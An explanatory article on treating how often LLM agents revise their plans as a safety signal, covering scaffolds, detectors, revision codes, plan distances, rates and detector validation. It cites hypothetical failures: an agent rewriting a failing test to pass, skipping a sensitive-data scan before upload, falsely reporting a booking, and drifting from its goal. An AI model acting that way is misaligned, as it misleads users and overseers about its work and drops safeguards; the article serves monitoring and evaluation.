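# Replanning frequency as a safety signal in LLM agents

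## What a plan revision is and why its frequency might matter

An LLM agent is a software system that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, to carry out a task over many steps. The agent calls tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a database, and uses the results to choose its next action. It usually has a plan, and the plan usually changes during the task. Replanning frequency measures how often it changes.

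Plan revisions are appealing as a safety signal because an evaluator can count them without access to the model's internals, often while the agent is still running. An agent that keeps changing its plan may have lost track of its task or begun to work towards something its user never asked for. It may also be coping well with a series of broken tools, and the count can be the same in each case.

### An agent, its scaffold and its trace

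Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop that charges customers twice for shipping when they enter a discount code. The agent searches the code and writes a plan: delete a line that seems to add the second charge, run the tests, and commit the change (save it to the project's history). It deletes the line, but a test fails because customers without a discount code now pay no shipping. The agent reads the error, finds that the discount module adds its own shipping charge, and writes a new plan to restore the line, edit the discount module, run the tests, and commit. This time the tests pass.

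The model could not have done this alone. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary, describes the bare model as taking text in and putting text out, with no memory between calls. The scaffold supplies the standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions, the memory, and the loop that calls the model, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. Some writers reserve "harness" for the loop and "scaffold" for the instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words interchangeably, and adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

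The trace, or trajectory, is the ordered record of a run's messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. An agent may write that it has booked a flight while the airline's database holds no reservation. Plans and their revisions appear in the trace, but much of the harm that worries an evaluator occurs in the environment, so the evaluator needs evidence that the number of revisions is related to that harm.

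A plan is the sequence of steps the agent intends to take to reach its goal, whether it appears in the trace or the evaluator infers it. The model doesn't have to come up with the plan itself. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), for example, the plan is the series of phases prescribed in a coding agent's system prompt: locate the fault, reproduce it, patch it, and validate the patch.

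A plan rewrite is any new version of the plan in the trace, including one that only ticks off a finished step. A plan revision is a rewrite that changes the remaining steps, their order, the goal or a safeguard (a condition that must hold before a sensitive action). A trigger is an event that gives the agent a reason to revise, such as the failed test in the shop example. The revision rate is the number of revisions divided by a count such as steps taken or failures met.

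Revisions also differ in size. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a program that reads student records one by one under a limit on tool calls. A reviewing model may keep the program, correct the file path in the next call, or replace the whole loop with batched reads. The paper distinguishes the scope of change that the scaffold allows from the scope that the agent uses. This distinction affects how revision counts should be read, because an agent without permission to replace its workflow will show no large revisions, even when it needs one.

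### Why "the plan changed" has no single meaning

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method for having an agent decide step by step. The agent writes a thought in free text, takes an action, reads the resulting observation, and repeats. Formally, *ReAct* adds language to the set of possible actions, so writing a thought counts as an action. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the context and shapes what follows. Thoughts may create, track or adjust a plan, but the plan exists only as remarks scattered through the trace, not as a separate object. In the shop example, the agent would revise its plan by writing, after the failed test, that the fault must lie in the discount module. For tasks with many actions, *ReAct* lets the model decide when to write a thought, so a model that writes more thoughts may show more revisions than one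 that writes fewer but otherwise behaves identically.

In a second arrangement, the agent plans first and then executes. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that breaks the request into steps and an executor that turns each step into clicks or tool calls. Xu (2026), in the survey *AI Agent Systems*, favours such a split partly for the control it gives, since the planner can state constraints, the executor can work under stricter permissions, and a person can approve the high-impact steps. In the pure form of this arrangement, the plan is static. Erdogan and colleagues note that the executor may blindly follow the original steps even if a search returns nothing. The number of plan revisions is then always zero, and "the plan changed" can only mean that the executor's actions departed from the written plan.

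Planning with revision on demand lies between these. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes all three in one notation, where *q* is the user's request, *a* is an action, *o* is the observation after it, and π is the model.

- Step by step: the next action comes from π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁).
- Plan first: the whole plan comes from π(*q*).
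- Revision on demand: the first plan comes from π(*q*); if step *k* fails, a new one comes from π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ).

When the on-demand agent replans, it uses the same history a step-by-step agent would have at that point. The two agents differ in when they use it.

When an agent revises its plan on demand, the number of revisions is roughly the number of times the scaffold's trigger rule fired. The count therefore depends in good part on which rule the designer chose, and designers choose very different ones. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compares four rules for agents that work alongside a partner: replanning every ten steps, whenever the partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item, when a separate judge model triggers it, and on a contradiction.

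Real systems complicate this further because they can rewrite a plan to add new information without changing the approach. To avoid relying on a static plan, Erdogan and colleagues have the planner write a new one after every step. For example, when the agent is asked to follow the top contributor to a software project, the original plan can only say "identify the top contributor". Once the executor has opened the right page, the next plan includes the contributor's name.

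*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two kinds of agent on tasks where the agent cannot see everything at the start. A conservative agent plans only as far as the facts it has observed, then extends the plan as it learns more. An aggressive agent fills the gaps with assumptions, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when an action fails. A new plan therefore means that an aggressive agent guessed wrong, but for a conservative agent it mostly means that the task is going as expected.

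The shop bug gives a different record under each scaffold. A step-by-step agent leaves one revision, which the evaluator has to infer from prose. A static plan leaves none, and the executor either stops at the failed test or commits broken code. Revision on demand leaves one new plan object. A planner that runs after every step leaves four rewrites before the commit, but only one changes course. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes the tradeoff behind these designs: committing early to a plan makes an agent more coherent but also fragile when something unforeseen happens. A designer may accept more replanning just because they expect a less predictable environment.

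### Means, goal and safeguard

Most revisions change the means and keep the goal. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a cook who has no salt uses soy sauce and pepper instead, but still makes the same dish. An agent that edits the discount module instead of the line it first suspected is making the same kind of change.

A revision can also change the goal. Suppose the coding agent rewrites the failing test so that it passes. The agent's goal is now to pass the test, and some customers still pay the wrong amount. A change of goal is legitimate when the user asks for one, so the evaluator has to check whether the user did.

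*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a revision that changes a safeguard. An agent must scan a report for sensitive information, verify authorisation, and then upload it, but the scanning service goes down. The agent may find another scanner, which changes the means and keeps the safeguard, or it may upload the report directly, which drops the safeguard. Both revisions have the same trigger, add one to the revision count, and deliver the upload that the user wanted. Ma and colleagues conclude that a new route must not remove a condition on the old route's effects.

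An evaluator also can't tell the difference from a list of tools. In another of their examples, a backup service fails, and the agent either copies a file and then modifies it, or modifies it and then copies it. Both plans contain the same two operations and leave a backup file, but only copying first preserves the original. A safeguard can also lapse without a revision. If the file changes after the scan, the scan no longer covers its current contents.

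### What a high rate could mean

The most favorable explanation for frequent revisions is that the agent repeatedly had good reasons to revise its plan and responded to them. If so, each revision should follow a trigger and address it, the same obstacle should not keep returning, and the goal and safeguards should stay in place. Some triggers may themselves concern safety. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on embodied agents, lists safety and coordination signals as reasons to replan, alongside failures and execution drift. In such a system, a high number of revisions may show that a protective mechanism is working.

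Chen and colleagues define coherence as consistency between an agent's actions and a single evolving representation of its goal and plan. An incoherent agent, by contrast, should revise its plan without any trigger in what it has seen, and return to plans it had already given up. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes an extreme case in robotics, called plan churn, in which a robot's path planner keeps rewriting the first steps of its route though the environment has barely changed. The paper measures churn by a high number of replans within a sliding window together with a large edit to the start of the plan, measured as the number of step insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by plan length. An LLM agent is not a path planner, but the combination of frequent revisions, large changes and lack of cause is relevant to both. Ning and colleagues' test of whether a revision survives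 later reviews is also relevant. An agent that replaces each repair before it has had time to work is churning, even if every replacement looks reasonable by itself.

Another case is goal drift, in which the agent's behaviour moves away from the goal it started with. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses the term for behaviour that diverges from what the system prompt specifies. One would expect each new plan to serve the assigned goal a little less and some other goal a little more, with the agent's actions changing to match. This may not take many revisions, since one change of goal is enough. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), which ran its experiments in simulated stock trading, also counts drift through inaction, such as failing to sell holdings that no longer serve the assigned goal, and this kind of drift may leave no plan revisions to count.

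### What a low rate could mean

A low revision rate may mean the plan was good. If so, the trace should contain few triggers, the steps should succeed, and an independent check of the environment should confirm the result.

It may also mean that the agent had good reason to put up with a worn plan. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works this out as a problem of costs. A damaged plan leaves three options: repair it, write a fresh one, or abandon the goal and, for instance, hand over to a person. People may have approved the old plan and other agents may have arranged their work around it, so each changed step carries a price, σ. Let the repaired plan be worth Δ less than a fresh one, let *c*(repair) and *c*(fresh) be the computing costs, and let *D*(repair) and *D*(fresh) be the number of steps each option changes. Repair beats a fresh plan when

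σ × [*D*(fresh) − *D*(repair)] > Δ + *c*(repair) − *c*(fresh).

If repair changes two steps, a fresh plan changes eight, both take the same amount of computing and Δ is 3, the agent should repair whenever σ exceeds 0.5. Tewari shows that when disruptions recur and every revision carries a penalty, the best policy includes a band of inaction, in which the agent keeps a plan it would not choose if it were starting afresh. This theory describes how an ideal agent would behave, not how real ones do, but it shows that tolerating a flaw in a plan is not always a fault.

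Under-revision is a failure in which the agent keeps a plan after the evidence has shown that it no longer serves the goal. The trace should contain triggers with no adequate response. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes several forms. The agent may never mention contrary evidence that enters its input. It may acknowledge the evidence and carry on, like the verifier that noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified. Or it may change only the next action and keep the mistaken belief, so that the same loop returns in another form. A count of revisions can miss this last form, because the agent revises often without correcting the belief.

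An agent that revises its plan too rarely can also leave a trace that looks clean. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) attributes many agent failures to overconfident commitment, in which agents act on beliefs about the world that they rarely check. It compares them to the "bold" agents of earlier planning research, which carried out their plans without reconsidering them. An agent that never checks its beliefs won't observe anything that contradicts them, so its trace will contain nothing to trigger a revision. The evaluator has to examine the environment to tell such a run from one with a good plan.

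Neither end of the scale is safe by default, then, and task performance can peak at a middling frequency of planning.

### The exact question and the order of work

Hard tasks produce more failures, which lead to more revisions and probably more occasions for a harmful shortcut. A raw correlation between revisions and unsafe actions could therefore appear even if the revisions carried no information of their own. The scaffold's trigger rule and the structure of the task can also shift the number of revisions without any change in the model. In Tewari's analysis, one broken action in a plan of *n* steps forces the agent to recheck 1 + *R*/*n* steps on average, where *R* is the number of ordered pairs in which one step depends, directly or indirectly, on the other. This average is 1 for ten independent steps and 5.5 for ten steps in a strict chain.

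Let *U* be the event that a run contains an unsafe action, *F* the revision rate, *D* the task's difficulty, *S* the scaffold and *M* the model. The question is whether P(*U* | *F*, *D*, *S*, *M*) differs from P(*U* | *D*, *S*, *M*). An evaluator who knows the task, the scaffold and the model can already estimate the risk, so the revision rate is useful only if it improves that estimate on runs the evaluator has not yet seen. It can improve the estimate without being a cause of the unsafe action.

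An evaluator who wants an answer works in this order:

1. Find the plan in each trace, mark every rewrite, separate revisions from progress updates, and fix the denominator of the rate.
2. Establish how often a competent agent revises on comparable tasks, since "high" and "low" mean nothing without a baseline.
3. Compare runs that share a scaffold and a model and are alike in difficulty, or adjust for the differences.
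4. Read the revisions themselves: what triggered each one, and whether it changed the means, the goal or a safeguard.
5. Label unsafe actions from their effects in the environment, separately from the revision labels, and test whether the rate adds anything. If a dropped safeguard counts both as a revision and as the unsafe act, the two will correlate by definition.
6. Only then put the count in a monitor, using revisions that occur early enough for someone to intervene.

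## Finding and counting plan revisions in a trace

An evaluator has to find the plans in a trace before calculating a revision rate. A plan may appear as a separate block, as remarks scattered through the agent's reasoning, or only as a pattern in the agent's actions. Each case needs a different detector, with different kinds of errors.

### Comparing explicit plans

Plan revisions are easiest to find when the scaffold makes the agent write its plan in a fixed place, such as a block of text under a heading like "PLAN" or a to-do list that the agent replaces each time it calls a plan tool. A detector collects the versions in order, splits each one into steps, matches steps that mean the same thing across versions, and lists the unmatched steps.

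Suppose the coding agent from the online shop plans three steps: delete the line, run the tests, commit. After the first edit, it calls the plan tool again with the same steps and marks one as done. A simple text comparison finds a difference even though the plan hasn't changed, so the detector needs to separate each step's status from its content.

Changes in wording cause another kind of error. If "run the tests" becomes "execute the test suite", an exact comparison counts one step removed and another added. Matching steps by meaning avoids this, but it can also pair similar but different steps, such as "back up the database" and "check that the database has a backup", where only the first creates a backup.

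The log can also inflate the count. Many logging systems save the whole conversation with every call to the model, so one plan may appear dozens of times in the file. The evaluator should remove these copies before counting revisions.

Explicit plans also don't show every revision, because an agent can change course without updating its list. To catch this, the evaluator has to compare the list with the actions. For a run of *T* actions and a reference plan of *M* steps, Xu calculates adherence as the share of the first min(*T*, *M*) positions at which the action equals the planned step. This measure is fragile, because a single extra action can put every later step out of position. If the plan is A, B, C, D and the agent does X, A, B, C, D, adherence is zero even though the agent carried out the entire plan in order. A detector should align the two sequences before comparing them.

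### Inferring plans from visible reasoning

When the plan has no fixed place, an evaluator can have a second language model read the trace and pick it out. Such a model is known as an LLM judge. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, built a set of these judges around what they call the Goal-Plan-Action framework, which sorts an agent's failures by where they arise: in the plan, in the actions, or in the fit between these and the goal. One judge scores plan quality, meaning how well the plan suits the goal and the available tools. Another scores plan adherence, meaning how closely the actions follow the plan. Both have to find the plan first, and their instructions contain the same procedure:

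1. Look for sections labelled "PLAN". The first is the initial plan and every later one is a replan.
2. If there are none, infer the plan from the agent's thinking or planning passages, or from a to-do checklist.
3. If that fails too, report that there is no plan to be found.

The judge must not use the agent's later actions to fill gaps in the plan. Without this rule, it could build a plan from the actions and then find that the actions followed it perfectly.

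For each replan, the plan-quality judge reads the preceding tool outputs, error messages and observations to identify the trigger. It then assesses whether the trigger justified a new plan and whether the new plan addresses it. A replan that is arbitrary or unconnected to any trigger counts towards the lowest score, which comes close to a test for unprompted revisions. The plan-adherence judge splits the trace at each replan and compares the actions in each segment with the plan in force at the time.

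Many of the plan rewrites that the labelling rule in step 1 finds are not revisions. Jia and colleagues tested the judges on traces from an agent in which a manager hands work to a search agent. The search agent writes a plan, makes up to four tool calls, and then writes a new plan, regardless of what happened in between. A count of labelled plans in such a trace therefore largely reflects the number of tool calls. Some prompts also require a rewrite at fixed points. In one example fault that Jia and colleagues give the judge, the agent fails to carry out the first two steps of its plan and then writes an "updated" plan identical to the original. The labelling rule counts this as a replan, but it is a case of under-revision, because the agent stuck with a plan that had stopped working.

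Jia and colleagues compared the judges' scores with human annotators' scores on 59 test traces, merging the two middle scores to leave three levels. The plan-adherence judge matched the human score on 86% of traces and the plan-quality judge on 70%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for adherence and 0.50 for quality.

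These figures concern scores, so they aren't evidence that a revision count is accurate. Two readers can both give a trace a middling score for plan quality and still disagree about how many times the agent replanned. The weaker result for plan quality is still a warning for evaluators who count revisions, because that score depends partly on whether each replan responds to its trigger, and they need the same judgement to decide which revisions were unprompted.

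A plan judge also needs explicit planning in the trace, so Jia and colleagues did not use the plan judges on a coding agent and a data-analysis agent whose traces contained none. In such cases, an evaluator should also skip the judge and record a missing value, because entering zero revisions would make an agent with an invisible plan look like an agent with a stable one. Where reasoning is visible, the judge can overcount revisions by mistaking a passing thought, such as "I could also rewrite the whole module", for a change of plan.

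### Inferring plans from actions

The remaining method uses only the agent's actions, not what the agent writes about its plan. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) turn a trace into a graph called a Graphectory. They applied it to 4,000 runs in which two coding agents, each paired with four models, tried to resolve 500 real software issues.

Every distinct action becomes a node. Two actions are the same if they have the same type and arguments, so opening the same file in the same way several times creates only one node. The node stores each step at which the agent took the action and whether it succeeded. Temporal edges connect each action to the next. Structural edges connect two places when one contains the other, such as a directory and a file in it. When the agent repeats an earlier action, the temporal edge leads back to an existing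 node and is called a back-edge.

In one of their examples, SWE-agent with the model Devstral-Small fixes a bug in the web framework Django. The agent finds the faulty file in steps 1 to 4 and writes a test to reproduce the bug in step 5. It edits the file in steps 6 to 8, then makes an edit that fails in step 9 and tries the same edit again in step 10. It reopens the file in step 11, edits a different block in step 12, and runs its test in step 13. It submits the patch in the last two steps. The graph has 13 nodes for 15 steps and two back-edges, one from the repeated edit to itself and one from that edit to the earlier view of the file.

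Graphs like this are hard to compare across thousands of runs, so Liu and colleagues also reduce each one to a short string called a Langutory. Each action gets a letter for its phase: L for localisation (finding the fault), P for patching and V for validation. Actions outside these phases, such as submitting, are left out. Consecutive identical letters are merged into one with a count, so the Django run becomes L₅P₅LPV. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the same agent fixed the same bug in a run that reads L₆P, which has no V because the agent never tested its patch.

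An action's phase often depends on context. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, editing ordinary source code counts as patching. Editing a test file, running Python code or running tests counts as localisation before the first patch and as validation after it.

A back-edge can occur without a change of plan, as the Django run shows. The back-edge from the failed edit to itself marks the agent trying exactly the same thing again. The back-edge to the file view probably does accompany a revision, but the evidence is in the next step, where the agent edits a different block. The graph would have contained the same back-edge if the agent had reopened the file only to check its spelling.

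A back-edge may even be part of the plan. An agent that intends from the start to run the test suite after each of three edits will produce two back-edges while following its plan exactly. An agent can also switch approaches without repeating an action, and that revision leaves no back-edge.

Phase strings give slightly better evidence. Liu and colleagues call a move to an earlier phase, such as from patching back to localisation, a strategic backtrack. If the action just before the backtrack failed, they attribute the backtrack to poor reasoning or tool use; if it succeeded, they treat the backtrack as ordinary problem-solving. For example, an agent that returns to the source code after a successful patch is probably looking for tests to run.

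In another run, on the mathematics library SymPy, the agent edited the code, reread it, and ran its test. The test showed that the bug was still there, and the agent went back to patching. The string contains two backtracks, but the outcome check flags only the return to patching after the failed test, which is also the only backtrack with a clear trigger for a revision.

The outcome check can't recover what the agent intended, because Liu and colleagues leave reasoning out of the graph. They argue that every action follows from some reasoning anyway and that individual reasoning passages are hard to tell apart. This keeps the graph small and the method fast, but it leaves serious gaps for a safety evaluator. If the coding agent from the online shop patches the code and then rewrites the failing test, the graph doesn't show this change of goal. The phase rules count an edit to a test file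 after a patch as validation, so the run is recorded as L, P, V, the same sequence a careful agent would produce.

Exact matching of actions causes smaller errors. In one run the agent viewed lines 2820–2850 of a file, then 2827–2850, then 2827–2900. Exact matching counts these as three different actions because their arguments differ, although the agent was looking at much the same code each time.

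An evaluator will get the best results by combining the methods. Plan blocks and reasoning can be used to find candidate revisions, and the actions show whether the agent followed through. If a trace contains only actions, it's safer to report backtracks as backtracks than to call them revisions.

### Coding what changed

Once the detector has found the rewrites, someone has to decide what each one did to the plan. Seven codes cover most cases:

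| Code | What changes | Revision? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status update | Only the record of progress | No | The agent ticks off "delete the line" |
| Elaboration | The detail of a step, with the same approach and effects | No | "Edit the discount module" becomes "remove the second charge from the discount module" |
| Reordering | The order of the remaining steps | Yes | The agent updates the documentation before running the tests instead of after |
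| Strategy change | The means of reaching the goal | Yes | The agent edits the discount module instead of deleting the line |
| Reversal | The agent returns to an approach it had given up | Yes | It goes back to deleting the line |
| Goal change | The result the agent is trying to produce | Yes | It sets out to make the test pass instead of correcting the charge |
| Dropped safeguard | A condition on a sensitive action disappears or no longer protects anything | Yes | It uploads a report without scanning it |

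A single revision can receive several codes. If an agent moves a backup from before an edit to after it, the revision is both a reordering and a dropped safeguard. Coders should record both codes but count one revision. Otherwise the revision rate would depend on how many codes each coder assigned.

Elaboration is the hardest code to apply, since a more detailed plan always contains something that the old one did not. A useful test is whether someone who approved the old plan had thereby approved the new one. They clearly had when the planner that Erdogan and colleagues describe fills in a contributor's name. But someone who approved "clean up the folder" had not approved "delete every file older than a week", so that rewrite is a strategy change even though it looks like added detail.

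The trigger belongs in a separate column, with the number of the step at which it occurred. It has to be something the agent had already seen, such as a new instruction from the user. Keeping this column apart from the codes stops coders from treating certain kinds of revision as bad by definition. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which an agent changed a file at step 14, saw tests fail in the next two steps, and restored the original at step 17. The failed tests are an obvious trigger for this reversal, which was very possibly the right decision.

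### Plan distance

The codes describe the kind of change but not its size. Research on automated planning had a measure of size before LLM agents existed. *Plan Stability* (Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina, 2006) compares repairing a broken plan with making a new one. It defines the difference between two plans as the number of actions that appear in only one of them, with a smaller difference meaning a more stable plan.

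Suppose a plan with steps {A, B, C, D} becomes {A, B, E, F}. Two steps are new and two have gone, so the difference is 4. This number grows with the length of the plans, which makes it awkward for comparing a four-step plan with a forty-step one. Dividing it by the number of distinct steps in both plans together gives the Jaccard distance, which runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common:

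distance = 1 − (shared steps ÷ all distinct steps) = 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.

The distance depends on which steps the evaluator includes. If the agent had already finished A and B, the remaining steps changed from {C, D} to {E, F}, a complete replacement with a distance of 1. In other cases, including finished steps overstates the change. Some agents delete finished steps from the list, so {A, B, C, D} becomes {C, D} and the distance is 0.5, even though the agent is still following the same plan. An evaluator can avoid both problems by removing finished steps from the old and new plans before comparing them.

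Splitting a step also distorts the distance. If C becomes C₁ and C₂ while A, B and D stay the same, the two versions share three of six distinct steps, so the distance is 0.5 even though the plan was only elaborated. The evaluator should therefore classify the rewrites first and calculate distances only for those that count as revisions.

The Jaccard distance treats plans as sets, so it ignores order. "Copy the file, then modify it" and "modify the file, then copy it" have a distance of 0. The Levenshtein distance accounts for order by counting the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping the two steps takes two substitutions in a sequence of length two, so the normalised distance is 1. Changing A, B, C, D to A, B, E, F gives a normalised Levenshtein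 distance of 2/4 = 0.5 and a Jaccard distance of 0.67. Anyone who publishes plan distances needs to state which measure they used.

Neither distance measures how dangerous a revision is. In an example by Ma and colleagues, an agent must scan a report, verify authorisation and upload the report. If the scanner fails and the agent switches to another one, the old and new plans share two of four distinct steps, so the Jaccard distance is 0.5. If the agent skips the scan instead, the plans share two of three steps, and the distance is 0.33. The revision that removes the safeguard is the smaller of the two, so an evaluator who examined only large revisions would probably miss it.

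### From codes to rates

An invented trace shows how much the coding matters. An agent takes 40 steps. After the first plan it writes nine more versions: five status updates, one elaboration, two strategy changes that each follow a failed test, and one reversal with no trigger. The basic measures are:

- Rewrite rate = rewrites ÷ steps = 9/40 = 0.225
- Revision rate = revisions ÷ steps = 3/40 = 0.075
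- Unprompted share = unprompted revisions ÷ revisions = 1/3

Counting every new version gives a rate three times as high as counting only revisions. The six extra rewrites reflect how often this agent tidies its list more than they reflect its stability. The unprompted share is more relevant to safety, but here it is based on only three events, and recoding one of them could change it to 0 or 2/3. It is informative only when the evaluator pools many runs.

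Revisions can also be counted per token, per failure or per trigger, meaning an event that gives the agent a reason to change its plan, instead of per step. Suppose the agent also wrote 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. It met five failures: the two failed tests and three network timeouts that went away when it tried again. A search result also contradicted its plan, but the agent ignored it. The two failed tests and the search result count as three triggers, but the timeouts don't count because they gave the agent no reason to change its plan.

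| Denominator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3 revisions ÷ 40 steps | 0.075 per step |
| Tokens | 3 revisions ÷ 60 thousand tokens | 0.05 per thousand tokens |
| Failures | 3 revisions ÷ 5 failures | 0.6 per failure |
| Triggers | 2 triggers that led to a revision ÷ 3 triggers | 0.67 |

Steps are easy to count, but scaffolds divide work into steps differently. An agent may chain several shell commands into one call, and Liu and colleagues split such calls into their parts before they build the graph. The same run could then have 40 steps in one analysis and 60 in another, which would lower its revision rate by a third. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but if two models make the same number of revisions and one writes twice as much, its rate is half as high. The evaluator also has to specify whether tool outputs count, since one long web page can contain more tokens than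 everything the agent wrote.

Dividing by failures adjusts for how much went wrong, but the number of failures partly depends on the agent. For example, an agent that never runs a test has no failed tests. The rate is also undefined for a run without failures. Failures also include minor events such as the timeouts, where retrying was the correct response.

Counting revisions per trigger comes closest to measuring what an evaluator wants to know. The numerator must exclude the unprompted reversal, which was not a response to any trigger and belongs in the unprompted share instead. The resulting response rate in this trace is 2/3, and the search result that the agent ignored is a candidate for under-revision, which a rate per step would not have revealed. However, someone must judge what counted as a reason to revise, and coders who know that the agent changed its plan will tend to find a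 reason for it. They should therefore mark the triggers with the later steps hidden, before they look for revisions.

Evaluators can average revision rates across runs by taking the mean of the runs' rates or by dividing all revisions by all steps. If one run has 1 revision in 10 steps and another has 3 in 90, the first method gives 0.067 and the second gives 0.04. The first weights runs equally, and the second weights steps equally. Either can be right, but two evaluators who choose differently may disagree about which agent revises more.

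### Loop rate and consistency between runs

Two other measures resemble the revision rate closely enough to cause confusion. One is the loop rate, which measures repetition. For a run of *T* steps, Xu defines it as

loop rate = 1 − (number of unique actions or states ÷ *T*).

In the Django run, 13 of the 15 actions were distinct, so the loop rate is 1 − 13/15 = 0.13. The DeepSeek-V3 run took nine steps without a repeat, so its loop rate is 0, even though it's the one that submitted an untested patch.

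A high loop rate can mean that an agent is stuck, but it can also come from checking a slow download every minute. The rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts unique actions or unique states, because an agent that runs the same test after every edit repeats the action on different code each time. Loop rate and revision rate can move in opposite directions, so evaluators need both to separate repetition from changes of direction. An agent that retries the same broken step thirty times has a high loop rate and no revisions, while one that takes up a new approach after every step has many revisions and perhaps no loops.

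The other measure is trajectory consistency, which compares separate runs of the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times and compared every pair of runs. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the mix of action types differed, and the normalised Levenshtein distance to measure how much the order differed. They subtracted each average distance from 1 to get a consistency score, so 1 means that all the runs were alike on that measure. If one run takes actions A, B, C, D and another takes A, C, B, D, the mix is identical and scores 1, while the order scores 0.5.

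Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were much more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order in which they took them. An evaluator can learn little from this about revision within a run. An agent's runs can be perfectly consistent even if it revises its plan in every one, as when it starts with the same poor plan each time and drops it at the same failed test. Its runs can also differ without any revision, if it chooses a different route at the start of each run and follows it to the end. Trajectory consistency can still help an evaluator interpret a revision count, because a single run per task doesn't show whether the count is typical.

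### Validating the detector

An evaluator needs to check the detector against hand-labelled traces. The sample should include every scaffold and model in the study, both successful and failed runs, and some runs without any revisions. Goal changes and dropped safeguards will probably be rare, so it makes sense to look for extra examples of them. The evaluator should leave these extra examples out when estimating how often the detector errs on ordinary traces.

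Two people should label each trace independently, without seeing the detector's output or whether the run succeeded. Raw agreement between them will look impressive, because most steps contain no revision. Suppose that in a 40-step trace each coder marks three steps and they agree on two of them. They also agree on 36 steps without a revision, so their raw agreement is 38/40, or 95%. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that chance alone would produce:

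κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₑ = (3/40)² + (37/40)² ≈ 0.86, and kappa is about 0.64. That is decent agreement, but much weaker than the raw 95% suggests. If the coders can't do better after discussing their disagreements and tightening the definitions, there is no firm standard for testing a detector.

The comparison with the detector must go event by event. For example, the detector might correctly flag the two strategy changes in the invented trace, wrongly flag the elaboration, and miss the unprompted reversal, which is the one that matters. The revision rate would still be correct at 3/40, but the unprompted share would be 0 or 1/3, depending on whether the elaboration had a trigger. Two measures would reveal the error. Precision is the share of flagged events that are real revisions, and recall is the share of real revisions that the detector flagged. Both are 2/3 here.

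Overall precision or recall can hide a complete failure in one part of the trace. Liu and colleagues manually checked the signs of inefficiency that their rules had flagged in a sample of runs, and none of the flags in the validation phase were correct. The evaluator should therefore report precision and recall separately for each code, and for each phase if the detector uses phases.

Jia and colleagues' plan-quality judge caught 15 of 17 relevant errors in the traces they used for development and 10 of 14 in the test traces. The judge may have adapted to the development examples, but with so few cases the difference may also be chance. Their judges also flagged some real errors that the human annotators had missed, and the calculation wrongly counted these as false alarms. It helps to have a person review each disagreement before deciding that the detector was at fault.

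Jia and colleagues also used another language model to check the judges' output on a larger scale. One judge with unchanged instructions caught 97% of the relevant errors according to human reviewers, but 79% according to the checking model. An evaluator who switches from human to automatic checking halfway through a study could mistake this difference for a change in the detector.

Repeatability needs a separate test, since a judge can give different answers on the same trace. Over five repeats, the plan-quality judge scored 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Automatically rewriting its instructions to reduce the variation raised the score to 0.81. A judge that makes the same mistake every time would score 1, though, so the evaluator still has to check the judge with its new instructions against the human labels.

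For a study of safety, the most damaging errors are those that differ between the groups under comparison. Suppose two models each make 100 revisions. The detector never raises a false alarm, but it finds 90% of the revisions of the model that announces its changes clearly and 60% of those of the model that doesn't. The counts will be 90 and 60, and the first model will seem to revise half as often again as the second. If precision and recall are known for each model, the evaluator can correct the counts:

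estimated revisions = flagged revisions × precision ÷ recall.

This gives 100 for both. The correction is accurate only on average and only for traces like those in the labelled sample, so a new model or a change to the scaffold requires new labels.

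## How often a competent agent replans

To judge whether 0.075 revisions per step is high, an evaluator needs to compare it with the rate at which a competent agent revises its plan on similar work. Research on planning agents offers no single normal rate, but it shows which conditions raise or lower it.

### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, found that how often an agent should reconsider its plan depended on how fast its world changed. Their simulated agents moved around a grid where holes appeared and vanished, and scored points by reaching a hole in time. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did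 better when it changed fast, because they gave up on holes that had vanished and noticed new ones nearby.

The grid kept changing while these agents planned, so they lost time whenever they reconsidered. Many test environments for LLM agents stay unchanged until the model has finished writing. An agent in such an environment can replan at every step without falling behind, but this uses more computing power, and experiments suggest that it also worsens performance.

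### When a new plan is worth its cost

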